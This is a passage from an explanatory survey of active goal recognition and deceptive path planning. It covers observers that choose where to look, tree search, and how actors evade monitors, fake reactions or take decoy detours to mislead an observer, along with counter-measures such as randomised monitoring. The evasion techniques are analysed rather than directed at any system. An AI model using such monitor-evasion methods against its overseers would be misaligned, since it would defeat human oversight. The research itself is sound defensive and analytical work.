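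A look can also be useful without changing the odds on the goal. If the caregiver had checked the middle and found it empty, the slide and the sand pit would still be equally likely. But she would know that the toddler had moved, either left toward the slide or right toward the sand pit, so finding out which side the toddler was on would reveal the goal.

This update takes little computation. In the smaller of the two grids that Zhang and colleagues tested, the actor occupies one of 100 squares and faces one of four directions, so with three goals the joint belief has at most 1,200 entries. Choosing where the observer should go is much harder. A POMDP that also included the observer's position and direction would have up to 480,000 states, compared with the 6,000 or so that Amato and Baisero could handle when they computed their policies in advance.

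### When the model of the actor is wrong

Empty views are informative only if the observer knows where an actor with each goal would probably be. Zhang and colleagues' observer assumes that the actor usually takes the best step towards its goal and occasionally takes a random one. But each actor in their experiments has a private map that gives some squares a higher penalty than others, and it follows the route with the lowest total penalty. The observer can't see this map, so some of these routes look wasteful.

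The observer treats each detour as an independent mistake, but an actor with a private map avoids the same squares every time. Suppose that actors heading for green dislike the branch square and cross it with probability 0.3, while the observer assumes 0.8. If the monitor reports nothing, the observer lowers the probability of green to 0.18, when the correct figure is 0.44. It expects to assign the true goal a probability of 0.75 on average, but the actual average is 0.57.

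In a 2026 follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues address this by adding the actor's type to the joint belief. The type stays fixed during an episode and affects which moves the actor is likely to make. For example, one type avoids walls, so the observer can learn from one detour to expect others. The designer still has to list the types, and the size of the belief grows in proportion to the number of types.

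### Rewarding the observer for confidence

Ideally, the observer would receive a reward equal to its belief in the true goal. It can't calculate this while planning, because it doesn't know which goal is the true one. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the expected value. With probability b(g), the true goal is g, and in that case the reward would be b(g). Averaging over the goals gives:

R = Σ b(g) · b(g) = Σ b(g)²

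If two goals have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The reward is 0.5 if the two goals are equally likely and 1 if one goal is certain.

The equality holds only if the observer's probabilities are accurate. If an observer gave one goal a probability of 0.9 when that goal was correct only half the time, it would still calculate a reward of 0.82, but its average belief in the true goal would be 0.5. Like the entropy score in Bisson's program, this reward can favour actions that make the observer confidently wrong.

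The two measures don't always rank actions the same way. In the example with four equally likely opponent plans, one provocation split the plans two and two, while another separated one plan from the other three. The even split is better by entropy, because it leaves 1 bit on average instead of 1.19. The squared-belief reward is 0.5 for both. After the even split, the observer always gives the true plan a probability of 0.5. After the uneven split, it is certain of the plan a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely plans left, so the average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = 0.5.

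The observer receives this reward at every step, with later rewards discounted, and tries to maximise the total. Identifying the goal early lets it collect the higher reward for more steps. Convergence also favours early recognition, but it depends on when the belief in the true goal crosses a fixed threshold, so the observer can't calculate it without knowing the goal.

The version that Zhang and colleagues tested also rewarded the observer for reducing the entropy of the actor's position. This gives the observer a reason to find the actor even if a sighting wouldn't immediately distinguish between the possible goals. Because of this added term, their results don't show how well the squared-belief reward works alone.

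### Choosing a move by simulation

Some of the usual methods for solving POMDPs add up rewards for individual states, so they don't work when the reward depends on the belief. The problem also has too many sequences of moves and observations to examine them all. Zhang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of futures and concentrates on the moves that have turned out best so far.

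The tree has two alternating kinds of branching point. At a decision point, the observer has a particular belief and position and has to choose a move. At a chance point, it has chosen the move and is about to find out what it sees. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the present situation, the program chooses a move at each decision point. It favours moves with a high average value, but adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
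2. At each chance point, it predicts the actor's next step and draws a goal and a position from the resulting belief. It works out what the observer would see if they were correct, then updates the joint belief.
3. When it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet, it adds it and gives it a starting value equal to the reward for the belief there.
4. It works back up the tree, revising the average value of each move that led to the new situation.

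After 100 simulations, the observer makes the move with the highest estimated value. It then looks, updates its real belief and searches again.

Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, give the usual rule for the first stage, known as UCB1, which Zhang and colleagues also use. The program chooses the move with the highest value of:

average value + C · √(ln N / n)

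N is the number of times the program has reached this decision point, n is the number of times it has tried the move there, and C sets how much it explores. Suppose it has reached a decision point 20 times. Turning left has an average value of 0.70 after 15 tries, and going forward has an average of 0.60 after 5. With C at 0.5, turning left scores 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92 and going forward scores 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99. The program tries going forward again, because five tries are weak evidence that it is the worse move.

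Many versions of this search estimate the value of a new situation by playing out random moves from it. Zhang and colleagues skip this step to save time, and earlier tests by Thomas and colleagues suggest that they lost little by doing so. In those tests, random play made the search five to ten times slower and rarely improved the results much.

### Four observers on a grid

Zhang and colleagues compared four observers on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. The actor and the observer can each move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. Obstacles block the actor's path but not the observer's, so the observer resembles a low-flying drone. It sees the five-by-five block of squares in front of it, except those hidden behind obstacles, and always detects the actor when the actor is in view.

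The observer starts 3, 5 or 7 squares from the actor on the small grid, and 3, 5 or 10 on the large one. It faces the actor but knows where the actor is only when it can see the actor. For each combination, Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes on ten random layouts, with three candidate goals in each episode. An episode ends when the actor reaches its goal.

The four observers differ in how they move and how they infer the goal:

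- The random observer moves at random and uses a version of the cost-difference formula, which counts only sightings.
- The search-and-follow observer uses the same formula, but looks for the actor and then follows it.
- The greedy chaser uses the joint belief and always moves towards the actor's most likely position.
- The tree-search observer uses the joint belief and chooses its moves by simulation.

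The table shows how often each observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the end of the episode:

| Grid and starting distance | Random | Search and follow | Greedy chaser | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 squares | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Small, 5 squares | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Small, 7 squares | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Large, 3 squares | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
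| Large, 5 squares | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Large, 10 squares | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The random observer scores below the one in three it could get by guessing, because an observer that never sees the actor gives each goal a probability of one third, which counts as a failure in the test.

Both observers with a joint belief did better than the other two in every row. Most of the differences between the chaser and tree search are small. A difference of 0.02 is one episode out of 50, so tree search's lead in the fourth row comes from three episodes. Only the gap in the last row, 30 successes against 15, is clearly too large to be due to chance.

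Average convergence follows a similar pattern. When the observer started three squares away, tree search scored 0.39 on the small grid and 0.51 on the large one, and the chaser scored 0.35 and 0.45. At ten squares on the large grid, tree search scored 0.12 and the chaser 0.22. This average counts failures as zero, so dividing it by the success rate shows roughly how early each observer settled on a goal when it succeeded. At ten squares, this gives 0.40 for tree search and 0.37 for the chaser. Tree search was about as quick as the chaser when it succeeded, but it succeeded only half as often.

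### How much the empty views helped

The joint-belief observers also moved differently from the other two, so the table can't show how much of their advantage came from better inference. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by recording what each of the four observers saw and running both inference methods on the same recordings. The joint belief gave higher convergence for every observer, on both grids and at every distance.

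They attribute most of the difference to empty views. The cost-difference method does nothing until the observer sees the actor. After two sightings, it calculates an extra distance for each goal by adding the steps the actor took between sightings to the remaining distance, then subtracting the distance at the first sighting. Suppose the actor is 10 steps from both goal A and goal B when the observer first sees it. Six steps later, it is 4 steps from A and 12 from B. The extra distance is 6 + 4 − 10 = 0 for A and 6 + 12 − 10 = 8 for B, so A is much more likely.

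This works well if the observer sees the actor often. But if the observer has watched the approach to B for most of an episode without seeing anyone, it has good evidence against B, which the cost-difference method ignores. Zhang and colleagues note that a passive recogniser could be extended to model the missing observations, but say the computation would grow exponentially.

The joint belief can also favour a goal after one sighting, because an actor near A late in the episode is more likely to be going there than to B. The cost-difference method needs two, since the observer doesn't know where the actor started. The recordings therefore show that the joint belief is better overall, but not exactly how much of the improvement comes from empty views.

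### Why the chaser beat tree search

It is surprising that an observer that plans ahead loses to one that doesn't, especially when the actor is far away and planning should matter most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tree search didn't look far enough ahead. The reward rises sharply only when the observer sees the actor, but the search reached an average depth of only four steps on the large grid and eight on the small one. An observer that starts ten squares away needs at least five steps to see a stationary actor.

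If no move looked better than another, 100 simulations would reach a depth of about four. With four moves available and the same empty view after each one, there are 4 possible situations after one step, 16 after two and 64 after three, for a total of 84. A search that spreads its simulations evenly would therefore run out just after starting on the fourth step.

The moves probably looked much alike on the large grid. Going forward brings five new squares into view, so if the actor could be anywhere on the grid's 400 squares, the move has a 1 in 80 chance of revealing it. On the small grid, the chance is 1 in 20. With so few simulated sightings, the choice between moves would depend largely on luck.

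An observer that plans only a few steps ahead also has a reason to turn on the spot while the actor walks away, because in the open a quarter turn brings 16 new squares into view and a step forward brings five. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their observer did this.

The chaser avoids these problems because it doesn't need to predict that it will see the actor. It heads for the actor's most likely position, however long that takes. The prediction stage of the joint belief also moves probability towards the candidate goals over time, so the most likely position is probably often close to one of them. If the chaser arrives and sees nobody, that goal becomes less likely and the chaser sets off for another. A simple rule for finding the actor may therefore also be a reasonable way to test goals.

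However, sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tried tree search with the chaser's objective, which rewards the observer for being close to the actor's most likely position. Every step towards that position improves the reward, so the program doesn't have to look far ahead, but it still did worse than the chaser. The small number of simulations may be more important. The program values a move by averaging the results of everything it tried afterwards, including bad moves, and 100 simulations are too few to make that average precise.

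Thomas and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each action and got better results. In one of their problems, the observer searches a maze for a lost, stationary object. Planning one step ahead scored −37.7, and planning three steps ahead scored −30.8. Two versions of tree search scored −23.3 and −25.7. Planning one step ahead fails when the observer has already checked all the squares around it, because no single step then reveals anything new. The two versions of tree search took about 0.8 and 1.8 seconds per action, which might be acceptable for a drone but slow for a caregiver.

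They also warn that simple, short-sighted strategies often do well in information-gathering problems. When the observer had to locate a visitor in a small museum by switching on one camera at a time, planning one step ahead scored −16.9, while tree search scored −16.1 and −16.8. The observer could use any camera immediately, so it gained little from preparing for a later look.

### Searching deeper, or training in advance

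Zhang and colleagues suggest progressive widening to make the search deeper. Sunberg and Kochenderfer use it in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), where observations are so varied that no two simulations produce the same one. Without it, every simulation starts a new branch and the tree never gets past its first layer. Progressive widening limits the number of branches at a point to kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits to that point and the designer chooses k and α. If k is 1 and α is 0.5, a point visited 100 times has at most ten branches. Later simulations reuse existing branches, so they go deeper.

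Limiting the observation branches may help less when the actor is far away. Almost every simulated look then shows an empty view, so there are few such branches to limit. The tree is wide because there are four moves to try at each step. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that widening can also restrict the moves, and that this works especially well if the program tries preferred moves first. The chaser's next move would be an obvious one to prefer, but using it would make the method less independent of the domain. That independence is the main argument for tree search here, because "move towards the actor" makes sense on a grid but not when the observer is inspecting server logs.

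The 2026 paper instead trains the observer before the search begins. Zhang and colleagues turn the joint belief into an image that shows where the actor may be and which goals are likely. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train a policy that chooses a move based on this image. The observer earns reward for keeping the actor in view and for reducing the entropy of its belief about the goal.

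They tested it on grids with sides of 10, 12 and 15 squares. For starting distances of 5 and 7 squares, average convergence was as follows:

| Grid side | Distance 5, hand-written policy | Distance 5, trained policy | Distance 7, hand-written policy | Distance 7, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

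The trained policy did better than the hand-written one in five of the six cases, but never by more than 0.04. Its advantage was largest on the two larger grids, which is encouraging because tree search did badly when it had a lot of ground to cover. However, none of these grids was as large as 20 by 20, and the training and test problems came from the same generator, so the policy might do worse in a different kind of building.

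Both papers assume keyhole recognition, in which the actor's moves don't depend on where the observer is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a drone watching from high altitude. The assumption is harder to defend for the chaser, which does well by heading straight for the actor. If the toddler notices her caregiver coming round the hedge and runs the other way, a caregiver who updates the joint belief will treat the change of direction as evidence about whether the toddler wants the slide or the sand pit.

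## How an actor that hides its goal can mislead these observers

A toddler who runs away from her caregiver is only reacting, but if she wants the slide and realises that her caregiver is trying to work out where she's going, she can set off towards the sand pit and then head for the slide once the caregiver has relaxed. Zhang and colleagues leave actors who know about the observer to future work, and the other active observers described so far also assume that the actor isn't trying to hide its goal.

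Researchers call the toddler's trick deceptive path planning. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines it as finding a path that minimizes the chance that an observer identifies the destination before the actor arrives. In the paper's example, a convoy is escorting a VIP to one of five places, and an enemy plans to send an assassin as soon as he knows which one.

### Hiding the real goal or showing a false one

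An actor can make a false goal look more likely than the real one, which Masters and Sardina call simulation, or keep the observer unsure, which they call dissimulation. For example, a convoy that simulates successfully sends an assassin to the wrong place, while one that dissimulates successfully leaves him to guess, and he may guess right. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) compares simulation to telling a lie and dissimulation to a lie of omission. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) calls the two strategies exaggeration and ambiguity.

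Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the real goal more likely than any other, and deceptive if it doesn't. The last deceptive point is the place on the path after which every step is truthful. The actor wants this point to be as close to the real goal as possible. Counting the steps taken before it would be misleading, because an actor can walk in circles without getting closer to its goal.

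In the airport hall, a traveller bound for the left exit can hide her goal without taking any extra steps by walking straight to the far wall before she turns. She can also take the ten-step route through the right exit, which is four steps longer. On both routes, the last deceptive point is midway between the exits, two steps from the left one. The longer route makes the observer believe she is heading for the wrong exit, while the shorter one leaves it undecided.

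With a barrier in front of the entrance, she can no longer hide her goal without taking extra steps. Stepping left would reveal her goal immediately, so she steps right, walks round the barrier, returns to the middle and continues to the far wall. This takes eight steps, two more than she would need if she weren't hiding her goal.

A simple formula shows how close an actor can get before an observer who uses the cost-difference method sees through the deception:

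r = (c + a − b) / 2

Here a is the distance from the start to the real goal, b is the distance from the start to a decoy, and c is the distance between the two goals. The observer judges each goal by how much closer the actor has come to it since the start. Somewhere on the shortest route between the goals is a point r steps from the real goal and c − r from the decoy, where the two look equally likely:

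r − a = (c − r) − b

Solving this for r gives the formula. With several decoys, the actor uses the one with the smallest r. Every position closer to the real goal than this r is truthful. In the hall, r is (4 + 6 − 6)/2 = 2.

The best decoy often lies beyond the real goal. Suppose the real goal is six steps from the start. A decoy that is ten steps from the start and six steps from the real goal reduces r to 1. If the real goal is on a shortest route to the decoy, r is 0, and the observer can't tell where the actor is going until the actor stops.

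Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems from video game maps, adding three candidate goals to each. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of paths that were deceptive at two points on the way to the distance r, after which every path is truthful.

| Path | Mean cost | Extra cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, no deception | 215.9 | None | 40% | 12% |
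| Shortest path through the planned last deceptive point | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| Cheapest path to that point with no truthful steps | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| To the decoy first, then to the real goal | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Deceiving this observer up to the limit added only 15 per cent to the cost of the journey. Visiting the decoy first cost far more and didn't prolong the deception. It would also be less convincing to a person, who would notice that the actor reached the decoy and didn't stop. The cost-difference observer doesn't account for this because its ranking of the goals depends only on the actor's current position.

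These results are for an observer that sees every step and doesn't expect deception. Masters and Sardina think this is reasonable for a first encounter, but that an observer that meets the same actor repeatedly might adapt.

### A visit to the wrong landmark

The papers that introduced the active methods don't test them against actors that hide their goals, so the examples below, up to and including the monitor, are reasoned from how the methods work, and their numbers are illustrative. The examples assume the actor knows which method the observer is using.

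Suppose the fugitive in the police example wants to catch a train. While the police drone is at the library, a landmark only for the airport, he walks past it. In Shvo and McIlraith's terms, this sighting weakly eliminates the train station, and the goal recogniser then drops the station as a possible goal because he isn't on a shortest route there. The police put their roadblock at the zoo, and he turns round and catches his train.

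The observer prefers to test landmarks that belong to the fewest goals, so an actor can lead it to rule out every goal but a false one by visiting a single such landmark. The actor still has to know where the observer will be, because the detour works only if the observer sees it.

The same trick could work in problems that don't involve maps. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) uses landmarks to generate deceptive plans for planning problems in general. For example, an intruder in a computer network might open files on a server it has no interest in.

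Refutation, which also takes longer plans into account, is much harder to exploit. The fugitive can walk from the library to the station, so seeing him at the library doesn't refute the station as his goal. If the police have an accurate model of the city, any goal they refute is out of his reach, whatever he wanted them to think. But they could be wrong if he knows about a tunnel that isn't on their map.

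Observers can rarely rule out a goal when the actor can turn back, but a deadline lets them rule out more. Suppose the police see the actor at the library 20 minutes before the last train leaves, and the station is 25 minutes away. They can then rule out catching that train as his goal. More generally, they could keep every goal he still has time to reach. Their list would shrink more slowly than if they assumed he took the shortest route, but he would have to risk missing his train to mislead them.

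### One step out of the way

Gall and colleagues' path-blocking observer is even easier to mislead. If a traveller bound for the left exit starts with a step to the right, the observer rules out her real goal and stops because only one goal remains. She can then return to the middle and leave by the left exit after eight steps.

The cost-difference observer recovers from the same detour. It returns to even odds when the actor is back in the middle, and it favours the left exit from her seventh step onward. Gall and colleagues' observer can't recover, because it has given the left exit a probability of zero and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

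The detour could backfire if there were three exits. The observer would still have two possible goals and might put up another barrier to tell them apart, which could lengthen her route to the exit she really wants.

Giving more probability to ambiguous moves, as Gall and colleagues suggest for handling opponents, wouldn't fix this. Stepping right isn't part of any shortest path to the left exit, so it isn't ambiguous by their definition. The observer would also have to count longer paths, such as all those with up to two wasted steps. More goals would then stay possible for longer, so the search would have to look further ahead and take more time.

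### A faked reaction

An opponent can also fake its reaction to a provocation. Suppose an enemy commander is blockading the player's base and recognises the player's feint as a test. He sends some units in pursuit, as if preparing an assault. In the example with four plans, the observer then wrongly rules out both blockade plans, and entropy falls by 1 bit, just as it would after an honest reaction.

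The observer could avoid this mistake if its library included a blockade disguised as an assault. But Bisson and colleagues say that scripting every behaviour an adversary might show is virtually impossible.

Faking the chase may hurt the commander, though, because it opens a gap in the blockade. If the player has an army ready to break out, the commander may lose the blockade by pretending not to have one. If the player has nothing behind the feint, the commander risks almost nothing by faking the chase. An observer that expects deception should therefore prefer provocations where a false reaction would set back the actor's real goal. Bisson's score D doesn't include this risk, because it depends only on how the reactions divide the hypotheses.

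*Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a similar contest between moving agents. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a course of action and a follower responds. Here the leader chooses its trajectory so that the follower's response reveals what the follower wants. The follower may try to conceal this by making its response partly random. The follower sees where the leader goes but doesn't know the leader's policy or objectives, which makes it harder to work out what response the leader wants.

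### Avoiding the monitor

Zhang and colleagues' observer updates its beliefs even when it sees nothing, so an actor can mislead it by staying out of sight. In the monitor example, the observer expects actors bound for green to trigger the monitor 80 per cent of the time. Its belief that the actor is bound for green rises from 0.5 to 0.89 if the monitor is triggered and falls to 0.18 if it isn't.

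Now suppose that an actor bound for green knows about the monitor and usually goes round it, so that it triggers the monitor only 10 per cent of the time. The observer's belief in green then averages

0.1 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.18 ≈ 0.25

Without the monitor, the observer would have given green a probability of 0.5. Looking has made it worse off, because nine times in ten it treats the actor's absence as strong evidence for purple.

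The observer's own measure of success hardly changes. Its squared-belief score is 0.80 after a trigger and 0.70 after silence. It expected an average of about 0.75, and it gets

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.70 ≈ 0.71

Assigning even odds would score only 0.5, so the monitor still appears useful. An observer that never learns which goals were correct would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Suppose instead the observer knows that actors trigger the monitor 10 per cent of the time whichever goal they are heading for. Its belief then stays at 0.5 whether or not the monitor is triggered. Masters and Sardina cite Hespanha's point that an observer that doesn't know what to believe has to decide as if it had seen nothing. They also describe an experiment by Root and colleagues in which drones scouted a route for ground troops while an enemy watched. The drones flew over every road that could carry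 military traffic, so their flights didn't reveal which one the troops would use.

The observer usually won't know whether an actor is trying to avoid the monitor. It could allow for both possibilities, much as Zhang and colleagues' 2026 follow-up includes the actor's type in the belief. The table shows the observer's average belief that the actor is bound for green when it really is. Actors bound for purple trigger the monitor 10 per cent of the time throughout.

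| What the observer assumes about actors bound for green | Ordinary actor | Actor that avoids the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None avoid the monitor | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Half avoid it | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| All avoid it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An observer that assumes half of all actors avoid the monitor does only very slightly worse when the actor is ordinary, and it prevents most of the damage when the actor is deceptive. But it would still do slightly better against the deceptive actor without a monitor. To gain anything from monitoring such an actor, the observer has to make the monitor harder to avoid.

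### Hidden monitors and random looks

Suppose an actor heading for green has two routes, a direct one through the branch square and a detour that is two steps longer. The observer has one reliable monitor and can put it on either route. The actor would take up to ten extra steps to avoid triggering it.

If the actor knows that the monitor is on the direct route, it takes the detour and the observer never detects it. If the monitor is hidden and the actor thinks it is equally likely to be on either route, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 10 = 5 steps for the direct route and 2 + 5 = 7 for the detour. The actor therefore takes the direct route, where a monitor detects it every time. Hiding the monitor helps the observer only until the actor learns where it is.

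Shvo and McIlraith suggest that an observer could add constraints to its planning problem so that it chooses actions the actor won't notice. For the police, this might mean keeping the drone too high to see or behind buildings. The greedy chaser would find it much harder to stay hidden.

If the observer can't keep its habits secret, it can choose at random where to look. In the example, it could put the monitor on the direct route 60 per cent of the time and on the detour 40 per cent. The direct route then has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 10 = 6 steps, and the detour 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 steps. Knowing these percentages doesn't help the actor, as long as it can't see where the monitor is on the day.

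The actor's best reply is to choose between the routes at random too, because if it favoured one, the observer could watch that one more often. If the actor takes each route half the time, the monitor detects it half the time. If actors bound for purple never use either route, a detection makes the observer certain that the goal is green, and no detection lowers the probability of green to 1/3. The observer's belief in the true goal then averages 0.67, whichever goal the actor has, compared with 0.5 if the observer doesn't look.

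Randomising has a drawback when the actor isn't hiding its goal. Such an actor always takes the direct route, so a monitor that watches that route only 60 per cent of the time misses it the other 40 per cent.

*A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies game theory to a larger version of this problem, in which a defender decides where to put sensors and which way to point them over time. It treats the choice of direction as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It cites a result that the equilibrium of such a game is the same whether the defender commits to its strategy first or both sides choose at once. A defender that randomises correctly therefore loses nothing if the intruder learns its probabilities.

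Unpredictable timing would help Amato and Baisero's observer in the same way. In the corridor, an actor who knew that the observer looks at about step 10 could stand at a different door at that moment and then walk to its real goal, so the observer would open the wrong door. Looking at random times would make this deception harder, but the observer would have to give up some of its own work for looks that come too early to be useful.

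### What the actor has to know and pay

Active observation can also make deception harder. In the hall, the barrier increases the number of extra steps needed to hide the goal from zero to two, which may be enough to deter a traveller in a hurry. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), which models the problem as a game in which each side is uncertain about the other, notes that physical limits on movement also restrict how much an actor can deceive. The actor has to balance misleading the observer against reaching its goal.

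The paper also questions the usual assumption that a deceiver knows how the observer draws its conclusions. All the tricks above depend on that knowledge. One step to the right fools Gall and colleagues' observer, but the cost-difference observer returns to even odds a few steps later. Staying away from Zhang and colleagues' monitor is very effective, but staying away from the library doesn't mislead Shvo and McIlraith's police, because an empty street doesn't rule out the airport. An actor that doesn't know which observer it faces may take a detour that achieves nothing.

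Earlier work also tends to judge deception by the observer's belief alone, but the right amount of deception depends on what the observer will do with that belief. For example, a traveller has no reason to take even two extra steps to hide her exit if the observer can't stop her once it knows which exit she is heading for.

### Experiments with actors that respond to the observer

I found no direct test of these active recognisers against an actor that knows about them. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* notes that much of the work on deceptive path planning concerns passive observers. Experiments on related problems give some idea of what might happen.

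Masters and Sardina describe a study by Shim and Arkin of robots that hide food like squirrels. A robot that believes a competitor is watching also visits empty caches. The competitor uses the activity it has seen to decide which caches to raid. The deceptive robots kept their food significantly longer than robots that visited only real caches. The hiding robot responds to being watched, but the competitor doesn't choose where to look in order to expose the trick.

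*Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to a direct test. An autonomous agent interacts with an opponent to gather evidence about its intentions, while the opponent may try to hinder it. The method generates a variety of adversarial behaviours and trains the agent against them. The paper reports that the trained agent outperforms POMDP methods, which suggests that an active observer can learn to cope with some kinds of deception. An opponent that studied the trained agent might still find a behaviour that the training didn't cover.

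In *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a follower tries to complete its task while misleading a leader, who gathers evidence until it can decide between competing explanations of what it sees. Each side adjusts its policy to the other's reasoning. In numerical experiments, leaked information changes the strategies the two sides settle on. This fits the monitor example, where the outcome depends on what each side knows about the other's habits.

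*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) shows how an attacker can exploit a defender's choice of where to look. The defender can't use all its sensors at once, so it chooses some at each step, giving priority to reducing uncertainty about situations where the choice of action matters most. The attacker knows the defender's current belief and picks the move that is worst for the defender in the short term. In the paper's example, the defender ends up sensing the attacker's vertical position, so it doesn't notice when the attacker gains an advantage by moving horizontally.

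The defender in that experiment is uncertain about the attacker's position rather than its goal, but a goal recogniser could have the same weakness. If it always chooses the most informative view according to its model, an actor with the same model can predict that view and act outside it.

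## A deceptive planner facing an observer that intervenes

An observer that has guessed an actor's goal can use the guess to obstruct the actor. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, by Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, plans routes for an actor whose observer can put an obstacle in its path to make the journey longer. Gall and colleagues' observer also blocks paths, but it does so to learn the goal and has to leave the actor a route that is just as short.

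These aims call for different barriers. The barrier at the entrance to the airport hall doesn't lengthen the traveller's route, so it doesn't help an observer that wants to delay her. To delay her, the observer has to block the way to the exit she wants. If it guesses the wrong exit, the barrier doesn't delay her, so she has a reason to mislead it.

### What a belief is worth to each side

Suppose a courier is driving to the harbour, and a rival knows only that she is going to either the harbour or the station. He can close the road to one of them. Closing the harbour road delays her by 10 minutes, while closing the station road has no effect.

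Suttle and colleagues give the rival's belief two values. Its value to the observer is the highest expected cost that he can impose:

observer's value = maxᵢ Σ P(G) · J(i, G), summed over the goals G

Here i is an intervention, P(G) is his belief in goal G, and J(i, G) is the cost of reaching G once that intervention is in place. Its value to the actor is the cost she will in fact suffer:

actor's value = J(i\*, G\*)

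G\* is her true goal, and i\* is the intervention that looks best to the observer. The example counts only the delay. Adding her normal driving time would raise both closures' scores by the same amount, so he would still choose the same road.

If the rival gives the harbour a probability of p, he expects to cause a delay of 10p by closing the harbour road and 10(1 − p) by closing the station road. He chooses the larger:

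| Belief in the harbour | Road he closes | Delay he expects to cause | Delay she suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Harbour | 9 | 10 |
| 0.6 | Harbour | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Either, at random | 5 | 5 on average |
| 0.4 | Station | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Station | 9 | 0 |

The rival's value is lowest when he is unsure, but how much time the courier loses depends only on whether he gives her true goal a probability above or below one half. At 0.1 he is as confident as at 0.9, but he closes the wrong road and she loses no time.

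### When a detour pays

Suppose that if the courier took the direct route, the rival would believe with probability 0.8 that she was heading for the harbour, and would close the harbour road, delaying her by 10 minutes. A detour that adds 3 minutes is worthwhile if it lowers this probability to 0.3, because he then leaves the road open and she loses only 3 minutes. If it lowers the probability only to 0.6, he still closes the road and she loses 13 minutes.

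The detour's value also depends on how likely the rival is to act. If he closes a road with probability q, a successful detour saves her 10q minutes on average, so it is worth taking only when q is above 0.3.

Staying ambiguous is less effective for the courier than misleading the rival. If the detour leaves the odds exactly even, she loses 3 + 5 = 8 minutes on average, which is better than 10 but much worse than 3. Ambiguity is also fragile, because at a belief of 0.51 the rival always closes the harbour road and she loses the full 10 minutes, even though he expects to cause a delay of only 5.1.

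The observer doesn't always obstruct the goal it thinks most likely. Suppose closing the station road would delay a driver bound for the station by only 4 minutes. The rival now closes the harbour road whenever 10p is more than 4(1 − p), or p is above about 0.29. If the courier lowers the rival's belief in the harbour to 0.4, the rival thinks the station is more likely but still closes the harbour road. A planner that judges deception by belief alone would count this as a success.

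The courier can plan to minimise the observer's value, which corresponds to ambiguity. She can instead minimise the actor's value, which corresponds to exaggeration, or making a false goal look likely.

Reducing the observer's value doesn't always help the actor. Suppose again that closing the road to the courier's destination delays her by 10 minutes, but she might also be going to an airport that the rival can't cut off. If he gives the harbour a probability of 0.3, the station 0.1 and the airport 0.6, he expects to cause a delay of only 3 minutes. He still closes the harbour road, and she still loses 10 minutes. A planner that minimised the delay the observer expects to cause would therefore prefer this belief to even odds between the harbour and the station, although the even odds would delay her by only 5 minutes on average.

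### Turning the values into a route

Calculating these values for every route the actor could have taken would be impractical, so Suttle and colleagues assume that the observer's belief depends only on the actor's current position. Each position then has one belief, one preferred intervention and one value for each side, and the program can calculate them all before the actor sets off.

They also approximate the chance that the actor is in a given position at a given time by the fraction of time she spends there in the long run. But an actor who stops at her goal would spend almost all of the long run at the goal. The program that finds the policy avoids this problem by counting only her visits before she arrives.

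Each visit to a position s adds a charge:

g(s) = γ^T(s) · value of the belief at s

T(s) is the smallest number of steps from the start to s, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 1 and the observer is equally likely to act at any step, the total penalty is proportional to the actor's expected loss. There is no separate term for travel, but extra steps usually add penalties, which discourages long routes.

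The designer can adjust how deceptive the actor's routes are by changing γ. Ten steps from the start, the weight is 0.60 if γ is 0.95 and 0.001 if γ is 0.5. With the lower γ, the actor can wander far from the start with almost no penalty, so she takes longer and more deceptive routes.

The program finds the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. It works in two stages, which come from Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*:

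1. Choose the expected number of times the actor takes each action in each position, so that the total charge is as low as possible. The actor must leave each position as often as she enters it, and must reach her true goal with the highest possible probability.
2. Among all the solutions with that charge, choose the one with the fewest steps.

The second stage matters when some positions carry no penalty. If the courier were penalized only for her added delay, every position where the rival would close the station road would carry no penalty. She could circle there indefinitely without affecting the first stage's result.

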